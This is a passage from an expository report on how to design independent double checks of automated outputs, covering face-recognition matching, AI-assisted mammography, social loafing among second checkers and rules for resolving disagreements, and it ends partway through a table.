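In the other task, the random labels were facts about the candidates' lives. One man had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with convictions, 26% the man who had been in prison and 23% the Coast Guard veteran. If two such people worked separately but saw the same facts, and each picked someone, both would choose the man with convictions about 26% of the time, compared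 with about 11% if the facts had no influence.

This experiment is not enough to conclude that facts sway people's decisions and scores do not. All the faces in the score task were white and all those in the other task were black, so the race of the faces may explain the difference. The three scores were also fairly close together, which may have reduced their influence. No list contained the real culprit, so the experiment could not measure how much a genuine score helps.

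A person's earlier decision can have a similar effect. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people 36 short videos that imitated security footage. After each video, participants saw a photograph and had to say whether it showed the same person. Before most photographs, they received a message stating whether a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good with faces, had called it a match. No software was involved. The messages were right exactly half the time, so they contained no useful information.

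Participants answered correctly about 83% of the time after a correct message and 76% after an incorrect one. People who received no message recognised the right person 82% of the time, and a false "no match" clearly lowered that rate. A false "match" lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%, which could be due to chance. The study is therefore weaker evidence about wrongful approvals, the error the police force most wants to avoid. Participants also had to remember the face in the video, whereas Lind can keep both images in front of her.

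People who scored higher on a standard test of face memory were no less affected. But only one participant scored at the level of a super-recogniser, so Curley and colleagues could not test whether real experts resist the influence.

### Judging before the output appears

A checker who decides before seeing the output cannot be steered by it, but she loses its help. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in three preregistered experiments. Participants, who were not professional examiners, judged whether two photographs showed the same man. A real face-recognition model labelled each pair "match" or "mismatch" and was right for 92.5% of them.

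In the first experiment, 80 people saw the model's answer from the start on half of the pairs and could ask for it on the other half. They asked for it on 27% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions. When the model was wrong, they did best on pairs where they had not asked for its answer. They probably asked about the pairs they found hard, so this comparison overstates the benefit of judging without the model. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the model's answer and could also ask for a similarity score. They asked for the score on 13% of pairs, apparently when they doubted the answer, and on those pairs they rejected correct answers more often.

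The third experiment is the most useful for designing a check. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without the model, 40 with its answer visible from the start, and 40 in two steps. In the two-step condition, they answered first, saw the model's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their minds. The table converts the published percentages into error counts for the two conditions that used the model.

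| Answer | Errors when the model was right (3,182 judgements) | Errors when the model was wrong (258 judgements) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before seeing the model's | 338 | 66 | 88.3% |
| Model's answer visible from the start | 192 | 73 | 92.3% |
| Final answer, after learning of any disagreement | 138 | 97 | 93.2% |

The model's answer helped people far more often than it misled them. When people saw it from the start, they made 146 fewer errors on pairs the model got right and only 7 more on pairs it got wrong, an increase that could easily be chance. The two-step procedure was slightly more accurate overall than showing the answer from the start, but that difference could also be chance.

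Delaying a model's advice until people have given a first answer keeps that answer independent of the model, but it did not reduce final errors in Kokje and colleagues' study. On pairs where the model was wrong, participants made the same mistake as the model 97 times when the advice was delayed and 73 times when it was visible from the start. Kokje and colleagues conclude that a delay makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, because participants changed a correct first answer to match the model's mistake only 31 times. But they compare those 31 changes with all 73 errors in the other condition, which include mistakes people would have made without any advice. In the delayed condition, participants made 66 such mistakes in their first answers.

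The first answers would be a good way to flag the model's errors. They contradicted the model in 530 of 3,440 judgements, and the model was wrong in 192 of those. A force that sent every contradiction to another officer would therefore review 15% of its pairs and catch about three quarters of the model's errors. It would miss the remaining quarter because the person and the model had made the same mistake.

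These figures also give a rough estimate for two checkers, although the experiment tested people one at a time. If two people's errors are linked only by the model's answer and whether it is right, both will be wrong on about 1.5% of pairs when neither sees the answer, 1.1% when one does and 0.9% when both do. In the invented example at the start of this section, the scores misled officers without helping them. Here the help outweighs the shared influence, so hiding the output from both people would leave more errors than showing it to one or both. The true figures would be higher in all three arrangements, because some pairs are hard for everyone.

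Showing checkers the model's output changes which errors remain. The model's mistakes make up about a third of the joint errors when neither checker sees its answer, and nearly two thirds when both do. If the model tends to fail on particular groups of people, showing its output to both checkers would leave those groups with most of the remaining errors.

Several conditions could make the influence stronger than it was in this experiment, and one is telling checkers that the software is highly accurate. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 people worked with the same model but received different statements about its accuracy. The statistical results imply that when the model was right, a typical participant judged a typical pair correctly about 95% of the time, whatever the statement. When the model was wrong,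 the figure was about 73% for people who believed the model was 95% accurate and about 80% for those who did not know its accuracy. Pairs that fool a model may also be hard for people, so bad advice may not explain the whole drop from 95%. But the gap between 73% and 80% comes from the statement, and an organisation can avoid it by not showing the software's success rate on the checker's screen.

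Experience may have the same effect as advertising. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people worked through a round of correct predictions and learned after each pair whether they had been right. They then relied on the predictions more and made more errors when a prediction was wrong. An officer who has used good software for a year has had much more of this experience than anyone in a one-hour experiment. People also rely more on automation when they are rushed, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025).

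### AI-supported reading of scans

In breast screening, software can act as a checker instead of an adviser. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which a radiologist reads second and sees the first reader's marks. Four radiologists each read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The marks came from commercial software for half of the cases and from one of five radiologists for the other half. The researchers randomized both the source of the marks and whether to reveal it. All the marks were plain boxes, so their appearance did not reveal the source.

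The final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the software read first and for 85.0% when a radiologist did. The software raised more false alarms than the radiologists, and the second readers removed only some of them. At the cancer rate of a normal screening population, these results would mean 208 recalls per 1,000 women with the software first and 168 with a radiologist first. Both figures are several times higher than in the real programmes described earlier, so comparing them is more informative than either figure alone.

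Second readers did not simply defer to the software. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the software had read first. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this to closer scrutiny of the software. Its mistakes may also have been easier to spot, since second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses.

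Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether a person or the software had made the marks, and in 13.6% when they did not. Labelling the source takes almost no effort, but the evidence comes from one small study with an author from the software's manufacturer, so it is weak support for a general rule.

Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers found 20 of 52 missed cancers, cancelled 193 of 394 false alarms and dismissed 13 of 316 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly. Every second reader saw the first reader's marks, so the study cannot show how many of the other 32 missed cancers a blind reader would have found.

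Larger studies measure how a whole screening service performs. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies with about a million screening examinations, published up to January 2024. They compared three uses of the software with conventional reading:

| Use of the software | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vote in place of one reader | 2% fewer (8% fewer to 5% more) | 12% more (10% fewer to 39% more) |
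| Sorting scans by risk to decide how many people read them | 2% more (2% fewer to 7% more) | 11% fewer (4% to 18% fewer) |
| Marks visible to radiologists as they read | 31% more (10% fewer to 91% more) | No clear increase |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the last row is based on only two studies. Sorting also reduced the number of initial readings by 44% to 70%.

These results provide little evidence about whether the output steers checkers. In nine of the 13 studies, researchers combined the software's output with decisions that radiologists had already made without seeing it, so it could not have influenced them. Those studies' results therefore apply most directly to a service that hides the output until people have decided, and may not hold in one that displays it.

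ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in the review, applied the separate-vote approach to 55,581 women as they came for screening. One radiologist and the software found 4.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.50 for two radiologists. Two radiologists and the software found 4.84, while recalls rose from 2.93% to 3.1%. Disagreements went to the usual meeting of radiologists. An organisation that counts the software as a separate vote can use the software's findings without showing them to anyone in advance, but has to settle more disagreements.

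In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, radiologists saw the output of software that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, with marks shown only for scores of 8 and 9. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and both saw the marks. The trial's first results, from 2023, showed 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the comparison group, with similar recall rates. So a programme can find more cancers even when both readers see the same marks. The trial had no group in which one of the two readers worked without marks, so it is unknown whether that would find still more.

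Some studies of real services cannot separate these arrangements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a 2025 study of 12 German screening sites, put an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists had used the software. That group therefore mixes examinations where one radiologist used it with examinations where both did.

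### What the safeguards cost

Hiding the score takes no extra checking time, but it removes information that may be useful, such as whether the software found a near-perfect resemblance or only the best of a poor set. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) examined whether showing the score affects accuracy, using 180 people and lists of 50 faces, modelled on the system that Italian police use. Participants saw no similarity percentages, saw them without advice, or saw them with an instruction to ignore them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions, but with only 20 people in each of the nine groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not vary the order of the faces, so it did not test whether a ranking steers people.

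Asking people to ignore the score is a poor substitute for hiding it. Among participants who viewed the faces one at a time, those told to ignore the score compared candidates with the target 47 times on average, while those who saw no score did so 27 times. The extra comparisons did not make them more accurate. Dror calls the belief that willpower can remove a bias an "illusion of control" and warns that trying can make the bias worse.

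Shuffling the candidate list removes the influence of rank, but it can add comparisons, depending on the existing routine. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) reports that fingerprint examiners typically compare the top 10 to 20 candidates. If the right print is first on a list of 15 and the examiner stops when she finds it, shuffling raises the number of comparisons from one to an average of eight. If the procedure already requires her to compare all 15, shuffling adds no time. The laboratory can also give each examiner a different random order. Each may still favour the top of the list, but they will no longer favour the same print. Gibb and Riemen treat shuffling as a possible change for the Dutch police that still needs research.

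Layout also matters. Stewart and Kukucka give the common advice to show candidates one at a time, as in police line-ups, so that people don't just pick the closest face. But when Naser and colleagues tested lists that did not include the right person, participants wrongly identified someone about 40% of the time if they saw faces singly or in a column of four, and 28% of the time if they saw several together in a grid. The difference between the grid and single faces was only marginally significant. Line-up research mostly tests witnesses' memory, while these participants could look back at the target image at any time, so a force should test its own layout before copying either approach.

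When the software proposes only one candidate, the force cannot shuffle the candidates, but it can mix in pairs that it knows do not match. This helps because people miss rare errors more often than common ones. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched faces when these made up 10% of the pairs, but only a quarter when they made up half. To raise the share of mismatches from 10% to 50%, the force would have to add 80 known mismatches for every 100 real pairs, so each officer would do 80% more work. Adding fewer would give less protection but would still show whether officers approve known mismatches. Stewart and Kukucka suggest using lookalikes who had died before the crime.

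If both officers answer before they see the output, the force has two answers that the software has not influenced. Each officer has to examine every pair without help, then look again at those where the software disagrees. In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, the software disagreed on 15% of pairs. The force must keep the locked first answers, for the reasons given for Lind's log, because both officers may shift towards the software's answer in their final ones.

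The force can save work by having only one officer, preferably the second, answer before seeing the output. If Lind never sees the output, the force also avoids the second look, but her error rate will probably be higher. In the same experiment, people were wrong on 11.7% of pairs before seeing the model's answer and on 7.7% when it was visible from the start. The force can recover some of the lost information by comparing her answer with the software's afterwards and sending contradictions for review.

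### Text from language models

All the experiments in this section used images, and none had two people separately check text from a language model. Their results may not apply to such text, because a checker has to read the machine's output to check it. With face recognition, an organisation can hide the machine's score and still have an officer compare the two photographs.

When both checkers must see the machine's draft, an organisation can still hide whatever accompanies it, such as a statement of the model's confidence, its explanation of its answer or another model's favourable review. It can also have one checker work from the source before seeing the draft. For a summary of a contract, that checker could first list the payment dates, termination terms and penalties, then compare the list with the summary. The other checker would read the summary against the contract in the usual way.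 Someone who has already listed a penalty clause is likely to look for it in the summary, whereas a reader who starts from a fluent summary may not notice that the clause is missing.

This takes longer than reading the draft, and for a long document it could use up much of the time the software saved. The organisation could limit the list to the few facts where an error would do most harm, or use the method on a random sample of drafts. A direct test would give two groups of paired checkers the same drafts with planted errors. Both members of each pair would start from the draft in one group, but only one member would in the other. The test would then count the errors that both members of a pair missed.

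## How to keep both checkers working

Even if Lind sees neither Reyes's answer nor the software's score, she may still put less effort into her check because she shares responsibility for the result, an effect called social loafing.

### Why people ease off

A checker may ease off because extra effort seems to add little, rather than out of laziness. Suppose that Reyes catches 90% of wrong matches and that the force drops a lead if either officer objects. If their misses are unrelated, he would also have caught 90% of the errors that Lind catches. The better she thinks he is, the less an extra minute of her time seems to achieve. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, a dissertation on how people inspect components without damaging them, cites a 1986 survey in which 66% of industrial inspectors thought they were unlikely to find a flaw that another inspector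 had missed.

In 1993 the psychologists Karau and Williams generalized this reasoning, proposing that people work hard on a shared task to the extent that their own effort affects a result they value. Effort should fall when nobody can tell who did what, when the partner is good, and when both people do the same thing. Many second checks fit this description. People sometimes work harder instead, mainly when they care about the result and expect their partner to do badly, an effect called social compensation.

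The oldest evidence comes from rope pulling. In 1913 Ringelmann reported that pairs pulled 7% less than their combined individual strength, and groups of eight up to 51% less. Poor coordination could explain some of that loss. But Bertović also describes a later experiment by Ingham and colleagues in which people pulling alone pulled less hard when they believed others were pulling with them. Poor coordination cannot explain that result.

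### Two people monitoring one machine

Much of the direct evidence on checking comes from the Technical University of Berlin, where psychologists simulated a chemical plant's control room on a computer. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) describes an experiment in which 46 people each did three tasks at once, including monitoring an automated process. Some worked alone. Others believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same process in parallel, and some of these also expected feedback on their own monitoring afterwards. People who believed they had a crewmate but expected no feedback checked the automation less often than the other two groups and were more likely to miss a surprise failure.

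*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) then measured what the pair achieved together. The 36 participants, nearly all students, ordered supplies and changed coolant while an automated system reported on a series of reaction chambers. The system might report "temperature high" and announce that it would reduce the temperature. To verify a report, participants had to open two readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen. The researchers told those who shared the monitoring that only the team's result would count.

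People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports, while those who shared the task checked 85 each. Together, pairs covered an average of 125, counting every report that at least one partner checked. The difference between 125 and 112 could be due to chance. If both partners had worked as hard as people did alone, and had chosen independently which reports to check, they would have covered about 137. Reduced effort therefore removed roughly half of the coverage a second person could have added. The experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught, because the automation never failed.

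Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that included the missing measure. People who shared the monitoring without expecting individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners together found no more than one person working alone. When participants expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

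A loss of a quarter does not always cancel the benefit of a second person. Let d be the share of errors that one person finds alone, and k the fraction of that performance that each person keeps when the task is shared. If the partners' misses are unrelated, the pair finds 1 − (1 − kd)² of the errors. This equals d, the result for one person, when:

d = (2k − 1) / k²

With this much loafing (k = 0.75), a pair finds more errors than one person working alone only if that person would find fewer than 89% of them. If the partners' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the break-even point falls to about 70%. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the benefit of a second checker where a single checker is already good, which is also where managers may feel safest about sharing the work.

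### One check after another

In the control room, both people watched the process at the same time. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments, published in 2022, in which Cymek and Manzey studied checks made one after the other. Participants again did three tasks at once, one of which was to check the quality of chemical products, either alone or as the first or second member of a team. The earlier ratings came from a team partner, not from software.

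Neither checker loafed when the second was blind. Cymek and Manzey had expected both to loaf because neither could see what the other had contributed. In the open experiment, the second checkers received the ratings of a partner who made almost no mistakes. As they learned how reliable he was, they checked fewer products, and they missed more of the defects he had overlooked than people working alone did. They did not put the effort they saved into their other task, for which they alone were responsible. First checkers did not loaf in the open experiment, perhaps because they knew a colleague would see their ratings.

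Even so, the open pairs together checked more products and found more defects than people working alone. The second checkers had an unusually good partner and other work to do, both reasons to ease off, yet they still caught some errors that the first checker had missed. This is evidence against calling every open check useless, as Scurich and Albright come close to doing for forensic laboratories. It does not resolve their separate worry about misplaced confidence.

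Cymek's 2024 study repeated the comparison with a single task, modelled on breast screening. Participants searched 320 grainy images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E. Each image was blurred until the participant moved a small sharpening window across it, so Cymek could record how much of the image they examined and for how long. Sixty people took part in the blind experiment and 57 in the open one. In the open experiment, Cymek showed the second checkers scripted marks, presented as their partner's. These marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and absent in the last quarter.

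| Measure | Alone | First checker | Second checker | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Open: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Open: seconds spent on each image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Open: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Blind checkers again showed no sign of loafing in either position, although Cymek had told them that only the team's result would count. In the open experiment, second checkers spent 21% less time on each image than first checkers, but only 8% less than people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. About two thirds of the gap between first and second checkers came from first checkers taking longer than people working alone. That increase narrowly missed statistical significance, but it fits Cooper and colleagues' suggestion that first readers of mammograms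 behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision.

The pairs found far more targets than individuals in both experiments. This agrees with the break-even calculation, because a person who finds only 40% of the targets leaves many for a partner. The blind and open pairs did about equally well, but they came from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Because the scripted partner never marked a harmless spot, the study cannot show whether an open second checker would reject a colleague's false alarm, or how Lind would treat a wrong match that Reyes had approved.

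In the Berlin experiments, people monitoring the control room loafed even though they could not see each other's checks, while blind checkers of chemical products and images did not loaf. The researchers have not tested why, but the control-room participants may have loafed because they could see the machine's diagnosis before they did anything. If so, they were in much the same position as the second checkers in the open experiments, who also received answers from a very reliable source. Two officers who each receive a match from good face-recognition software are in a similar position to the control-room participants, so hiding Reyes's form from Lind may not be enough to keep her effort up.

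### Looking without seeing

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first checker with a machine. They asked 42 students to search images of 320 circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. Half of the students worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot called Panda had already checked the boards and marked the defects it found. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers supplied the marks. The researchers marked every defect on the first 240 boards but left five unmarked on the last 80.

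People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, missing about 15%, while people working after the robot found 3.3, missing about 34%. Yet the two groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each board. Both said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who worked after the robot kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it revealed.

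The evidence for this is thin. By the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% or 7% of the time. Loafing is also not the only possible explanation. Those who worked alone had searched 240 boards for defects themselves, while the others had seen every defect already marked. The second group therefore had less practice at searching and good reason to believe that nothing was left to find. No group followed a human partner, so the experiment cannot show whether people relax more after a robot than after a colleague.

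An organisation that checks software output also has a good first checker and rare errors. If it monitors effort by logging how long each officer keeps the images open, it may not notice a problem, because Lind could spend her usual 40 seconds on every pair and still miss more errors than she used to.

### Partners who make mistakes

Bertović asked people with some inspection training to find and measure signs of flaws in ultrasound images of copper canisters designed to hold spent nuclear fuel. They had no automated help. In her first experiment, 29 people, mostly trainees, did the task twice. She told them once that they were working alone and once that a partner would examine the same images after them. They did equally well both times, but they missed only about one sign out of 37, so the task was too easy to reveal a modest loss of attention.

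Her second experiment tested whether a first checker's reputation makes the second checker relax. Fifty-five people checked a report that another inspector had supposedly written, and some learned that he had years of experience. Knowing this made no difference to how many of his errors they missed. The report contained 13 errors, more than Bertović had intended, and only five participants rated the inspector's work above their own. The checkers evidently judged him by his report rather than his reputation.

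On average, the participants corrected missed flaws and false alarms but ended up with as many measurement errors as the original report. Bertović attributes the improvement to social compensation, but her data don't establish this. Any competent check should improve a bad report, and she had no comparison group to show that the participants were trying harder than usual.

Her results and the Berlin experiments suggest that second checkers adjust their effort to the quality of the work they see. An older study that Bertović describes, by Conte and Jacobs (1997), found the same pattern in a task closer to checking text. Participants looked for 12 errors in transcripts, either alone or with a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer as the other checker. They made more errors when they thought the other checker was highly reliable, and loafed less when the researchers could identify their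 individual work. An organisation should therefore expect its second checkers to become less thorough as its software improves, even though the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The sessions in all these studies were short, lasting from about 48 minutes to two hours. In the control-room experiment, people who shared the monitoring checked slightly less as time went on, while those who worked alone checked slightly more. The experiment was too short to show whether those trends would continue. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers who ran the robot experiment believe that motivation falls much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

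People in a laboratory also know that someone is studying them, which probably makes them more careful than usual. Bertović describes an earlier study in which experienced inspectors spent hours on an area that they would normally have finished far sooner, because they feared that their superiors would judge the results. Once the researchers assured them that the results were anonymous, they worked much as they did on the job. If participants in the Berlin studies were also more careful than usual, those studies understate how much people loaf in ordinary work.

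Other differences could have the opposite effect. Students have little reason to care about imaginary chemicals, whereas a police officer may care a great deal about arresting the wrong man. Most of the Berlin participants worked with strangers, and Bertović notes that members of close-knit groups often work as hard for the group as for themselves. But colleagues who know each other well may trust each other too easily. The experiments are better evidence of which conditions reduce effort than of how much effort a particular workplace is losing.

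### What an organisation can change

Giving checkers their individual results is the method with the best support. Before checkers start, an organisation should tell them that each will learn how many errors they caught and missed. In both the 2013 and the 2018 experiments, expecting this feedback was enough to reduce or remove the loss. Neither experiment followed people after the feedback arrived, so the effect may not last if an organisation promises results and never delivers them.

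Rewarding officers for agreeing with their colleagues gives them a reason to copy, and rewarding time spent may lead to the empty searching that the robot study suggests. Officers' results should cover false alarms as well as misses, since an officer who worries only about misses can protect herself by objecting to everything. To calculate these results, the organisation needs items whose correct answers it knows, such as errors that it planted or discovered later. The story of the anxious inspectors is a reason to give officers their results privately and as help, at least at first, because an officer who fears punishment may slow down so much that the check becomes impractical.

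Named responsibility means recording what each checker decided and found, not just that two people signed. This follows from Conte and Jacobs's result on identifiable work. Asking checkers to feel responsible is unlikely to be enough, because the students who worked after the robot already felt responsible. The organisation could also give each checker a task that nobody else does. If Reyes examined only the eyes and Lind only the ears, neither would be checking the other, so it would be better for both to examine the whole face and for Lind also to write the only detailed description of the ears. The Berlin experiments did not test this, but Karau and Williams's model predicts that people work harder when their contribution does not duplicate someone else's.

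Managers should also avoid announcing who else will check an item, or how good that person is. Bertović recommends that inspectors know neither their colleague's identity nor the earlier results. Her second experiment suggests that hiding the name alone is not enough, because if Lind can see Reyes's work, she will soon judge for herself how reliable he is. In a simulation by Marold that Bertović describes, people worked harder when they heard that their partner might be slacking, but an organisation that spread such rumours would soon lose its staff's trust.

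Managers don't need to hide the second check from the first checker. First checkers who knew about it worked as hard as people checking alone in the 2022 and 2024 experiments, and did as well as them in Bertović's. In the open experiments, they also knew that the next person would see their work. A manager can safely tell Reyes that a colleague will read his reasons, which gives him a motive to take care. Telling him not to worry because someone else will catch his mistakes would remove that motive.

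Competing tasks may also reduce second checkers' effort. In one study, open second checkers cut their effort sharply when they had other tasks to do at the same time. In another, where searching images was their only task, they cut it much less. The two studies differed in other ways, so Cymek treats workload as a possible explanation that still needs a direct test. Until then, a force that expects Lind to fit her checks in between phone calls could give her a separate hour for them. This would add little to her workload if she already spends that long on checks, but it would delay leads that arrive just after the hour ends.

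## How to settle disagreements between checkers

Two careful people checking blind will sometimes disagree. A blind check catches errors only through these disagreements, so its value depends on how the organisation settles them. In the earlier example, Reyes is right 90% of the time, Lind is right 80% of the time, and they disagree about 26% of the matches. Reyes is right in 69% of those disputes. If the force always sides with him, its final answers will be right 90% of the time, the same as without Lind. Lind's check improves accuracy only if the force settles more than 69% of the disputes correctly.

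### Five rules

An organisation can act if either checker objects or only if both do. It can also have the checkers discuss the item until they agree, send it to a third person for arbitration, or report the most cautious conclusion. The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which each checker misses 10% of wrong outputs and objects to 5% of correct ones, with a correlation of 0.3. For discussion and arbitration, it assumes that 80% of disputes end with the right answer.

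| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act on either objection | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Act only if both object | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Discuss to consensus | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Send to a third person | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Report the most cautious conclusion | 3.7% | 8.3%, reported as "cannot tell" |

The first two rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Discussion and arbitration can reduce both, but only if the people who settle the disputes judge disputed items well. If they are right only half the time, misses return to 10% and false alarms to 5%, the same as with one checker. Disputed items are usually harder than average, so an arbiter who does well on ordinary work may do much worse on them.

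The most cautious conclusion depends on the task. In a face match it is "cannot tell", so the force approves a match only when both officers do. Acting on either objection would approve the same matches, but the force would reject a disputed match instead of recording it as unresolved. In cancer screening the most cautious conclusion is to call the woman back, which is the same as acting on either objection.

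### When two heads are better than one

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested when discussion helps, using a task in which no machine proposed an answer. Pairs of people watched two very brief displays of striped patches, one of which included a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person first decided alone which display contained that patch. If their choices differed, they talked until they agreed on one.

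Bahrami and colleagues concluded that people gain from discussion by telling each other how sure they are. In their first experiment, 15 pairs of similarly able people detected fainter differences together than the better member of each pair did alone. In another, 14 pairs could exchange only their choices, and when they disagreed, a computer picked one member at random to decide. These pairs did no better than their better member.

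Eleven more pairs could talk but never learned which answers were correct, and they still performed better than their better member did alone. This is encouraging for organisations, most of which seldom learn the right answers either.

Discussion stopped helping when one partner was much worse than the other. On trials where the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display, the pairs no longer beat the stronger partner. When the weaker partner had less than about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the stronger partner alone.

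A simple model fitted these results. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two people's sensitivities, which are higher the more reliably they detect small differences. If they share only their confidence and weigh it equally, then:

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive people together are 1.41 times as sensitive as either alone. An unequal pair does better than its stronger partner alone only if the weaker partner has at least 41% (√2 − 1) of the stronger one's sensitivity. Below that, the weaker partner is sometimes very sure of a wrong answer, and the stronger partner cannot tell that this certainty deserves less weight.

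If the model held for face matching and the officers' errors were unrelated, with Reyes right 90% of the time and Lind 80%, the pair would be right about 93% of the time. If Lind were right only 60% of the time, the pair would be right about 86% of the time, which is worse than Reyes alone. Lind would have to be right about 70% of the time for the pair to match Reyes alone. These figures assume that every match is equally difficult, and nobody has shown that the 41% limit applies to faces or documents.

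Workplace discussions can also go wrong in ways this experiment did not test. In the Dutch firearms cases described earlier, conclusions from higher-status examiners were more likely to be kept after a discussion. A force could ask both officers to write down how sure they are before they talk, and use test items to avoid pairing officers of very different ability.

### Why separate decisions should come first

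Bahrami and colleagues' participants always chose separately before they talked, so the results do not support going straight to a discussion. If Reyes and Lind discussed a case before each recorded an answer, the force could not tell from their joint answer how often they disagree, who usually yields, or whether discussion improves their answers. Whoever spoke first would also influence the other's judgment.

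If the officers lock their answers before they talk, the force keeps that information, and the officers need to discuss only the items they disagree on. The discussion may be short. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’* mentions a US hospital where radiologists spent an average of 2.3 minutes discussing each possible recall.

Some researchers settle disagreements by vote, without discussion. *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) describes a study that combined radiologists' separate answers by majority vote or by requiring a set number of votes. Groups found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than individuals, and nobody could dominate the others because there was no discussion. But the radiologists were reading test cases, and few organisations can afford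 several checkers for every item.

### Consensus meetings in breast screening

Because the Norwegian programme keeps both radiologists' scores, its records allow a comparison of three rules. Martiniussen and colleagues studied 487,118 women. After discussion, the programme recalled 4.1% of them and found 3,024 cancers. Their counts imply these results for the other two rules, if the radiologists had given the same scores:

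| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Recall if either radiologist flags | 10.3% | At least 3,024 |
| Recall only if both flag | 2.9% | About 2,327 |
| Discuss every flagged case | 4.1% | 3,024 |

The radiologists would probably have given different scores under another rule. A score of 2 means "probably benign", and they may use it freely because it leads only to a discussion. Still, the figures show how much a meeting can save when checkers are encouraged to report slight doubts.

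The meetings cleared 30,242 women, of whom 117 had a cancer diagnosed before their next screening and 277 had one found at that screening. Some of these cancers probably developed after the meetings. Even if all had already been visible, recalling every cleared woman would have meant about 77 extra recalls for each cancer.

Martiniussen and colleagues found that women flagged by a radiologist but cleared at a meeting had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer between screenings, compared with women neither radiologist had flagged, after adjusting for age and whether it was a first screening. An organisation that overrules an objection should therefore keep it on file, so that a later complaint or new evidence leads someone to look again.

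Nuala Healy of Cambridge University Hospitals led a study of similar meetings in Dublin, where the initial answers also came from radiologists, not software. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*, the readers disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screenings between 2010 and 2014. Panels of three to five radiologists, sometimes including the original readers, sent 40% of the disputed cases for further tests. These tests found 108 cancers, or 9.4% of all cancers diagnosed. A programme that sent women for tests only if both readers flagged them would have missed these cancers at that screening.

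The panels also missed some cancers. Radiology Business reports that 1,285 women returned for their next screening, and 12 of them had a cancer at the site the radiologists had disagreed about. It also reports eight interval cancers, evidently among the women the panels had discussed, since the whole programme would have had many more. On these figures, the panels caught roughly 84% of the cancers in disputed cases. The true share may be lower, because the study's records of interval cancers were poor.

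A smaller unit in Northern Ireland had similar results. Robinson and Johnston (2024) report in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* that the unit discussed 815 women at its meetings over two years, recalled 38% of them and found 40 cancers.

### Sending the dispute to a third person

A third person costs less than a panel and has no earlier answer to defend. The Dutch study of alternate months tested this option retrospectively, using human readers only. Arbitrating every disagreement after blind reading would have cut recalls sharply, but it would also have eliminated blind reading's entire gain in sensitivity over open reading without arbitration.

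Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues then tried a narrower rule in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*. They sent the third reader only disagreements in which one radiologist had flagged a low-suspicion finding. All other disagreements still led to a recall.

| After blind reading | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
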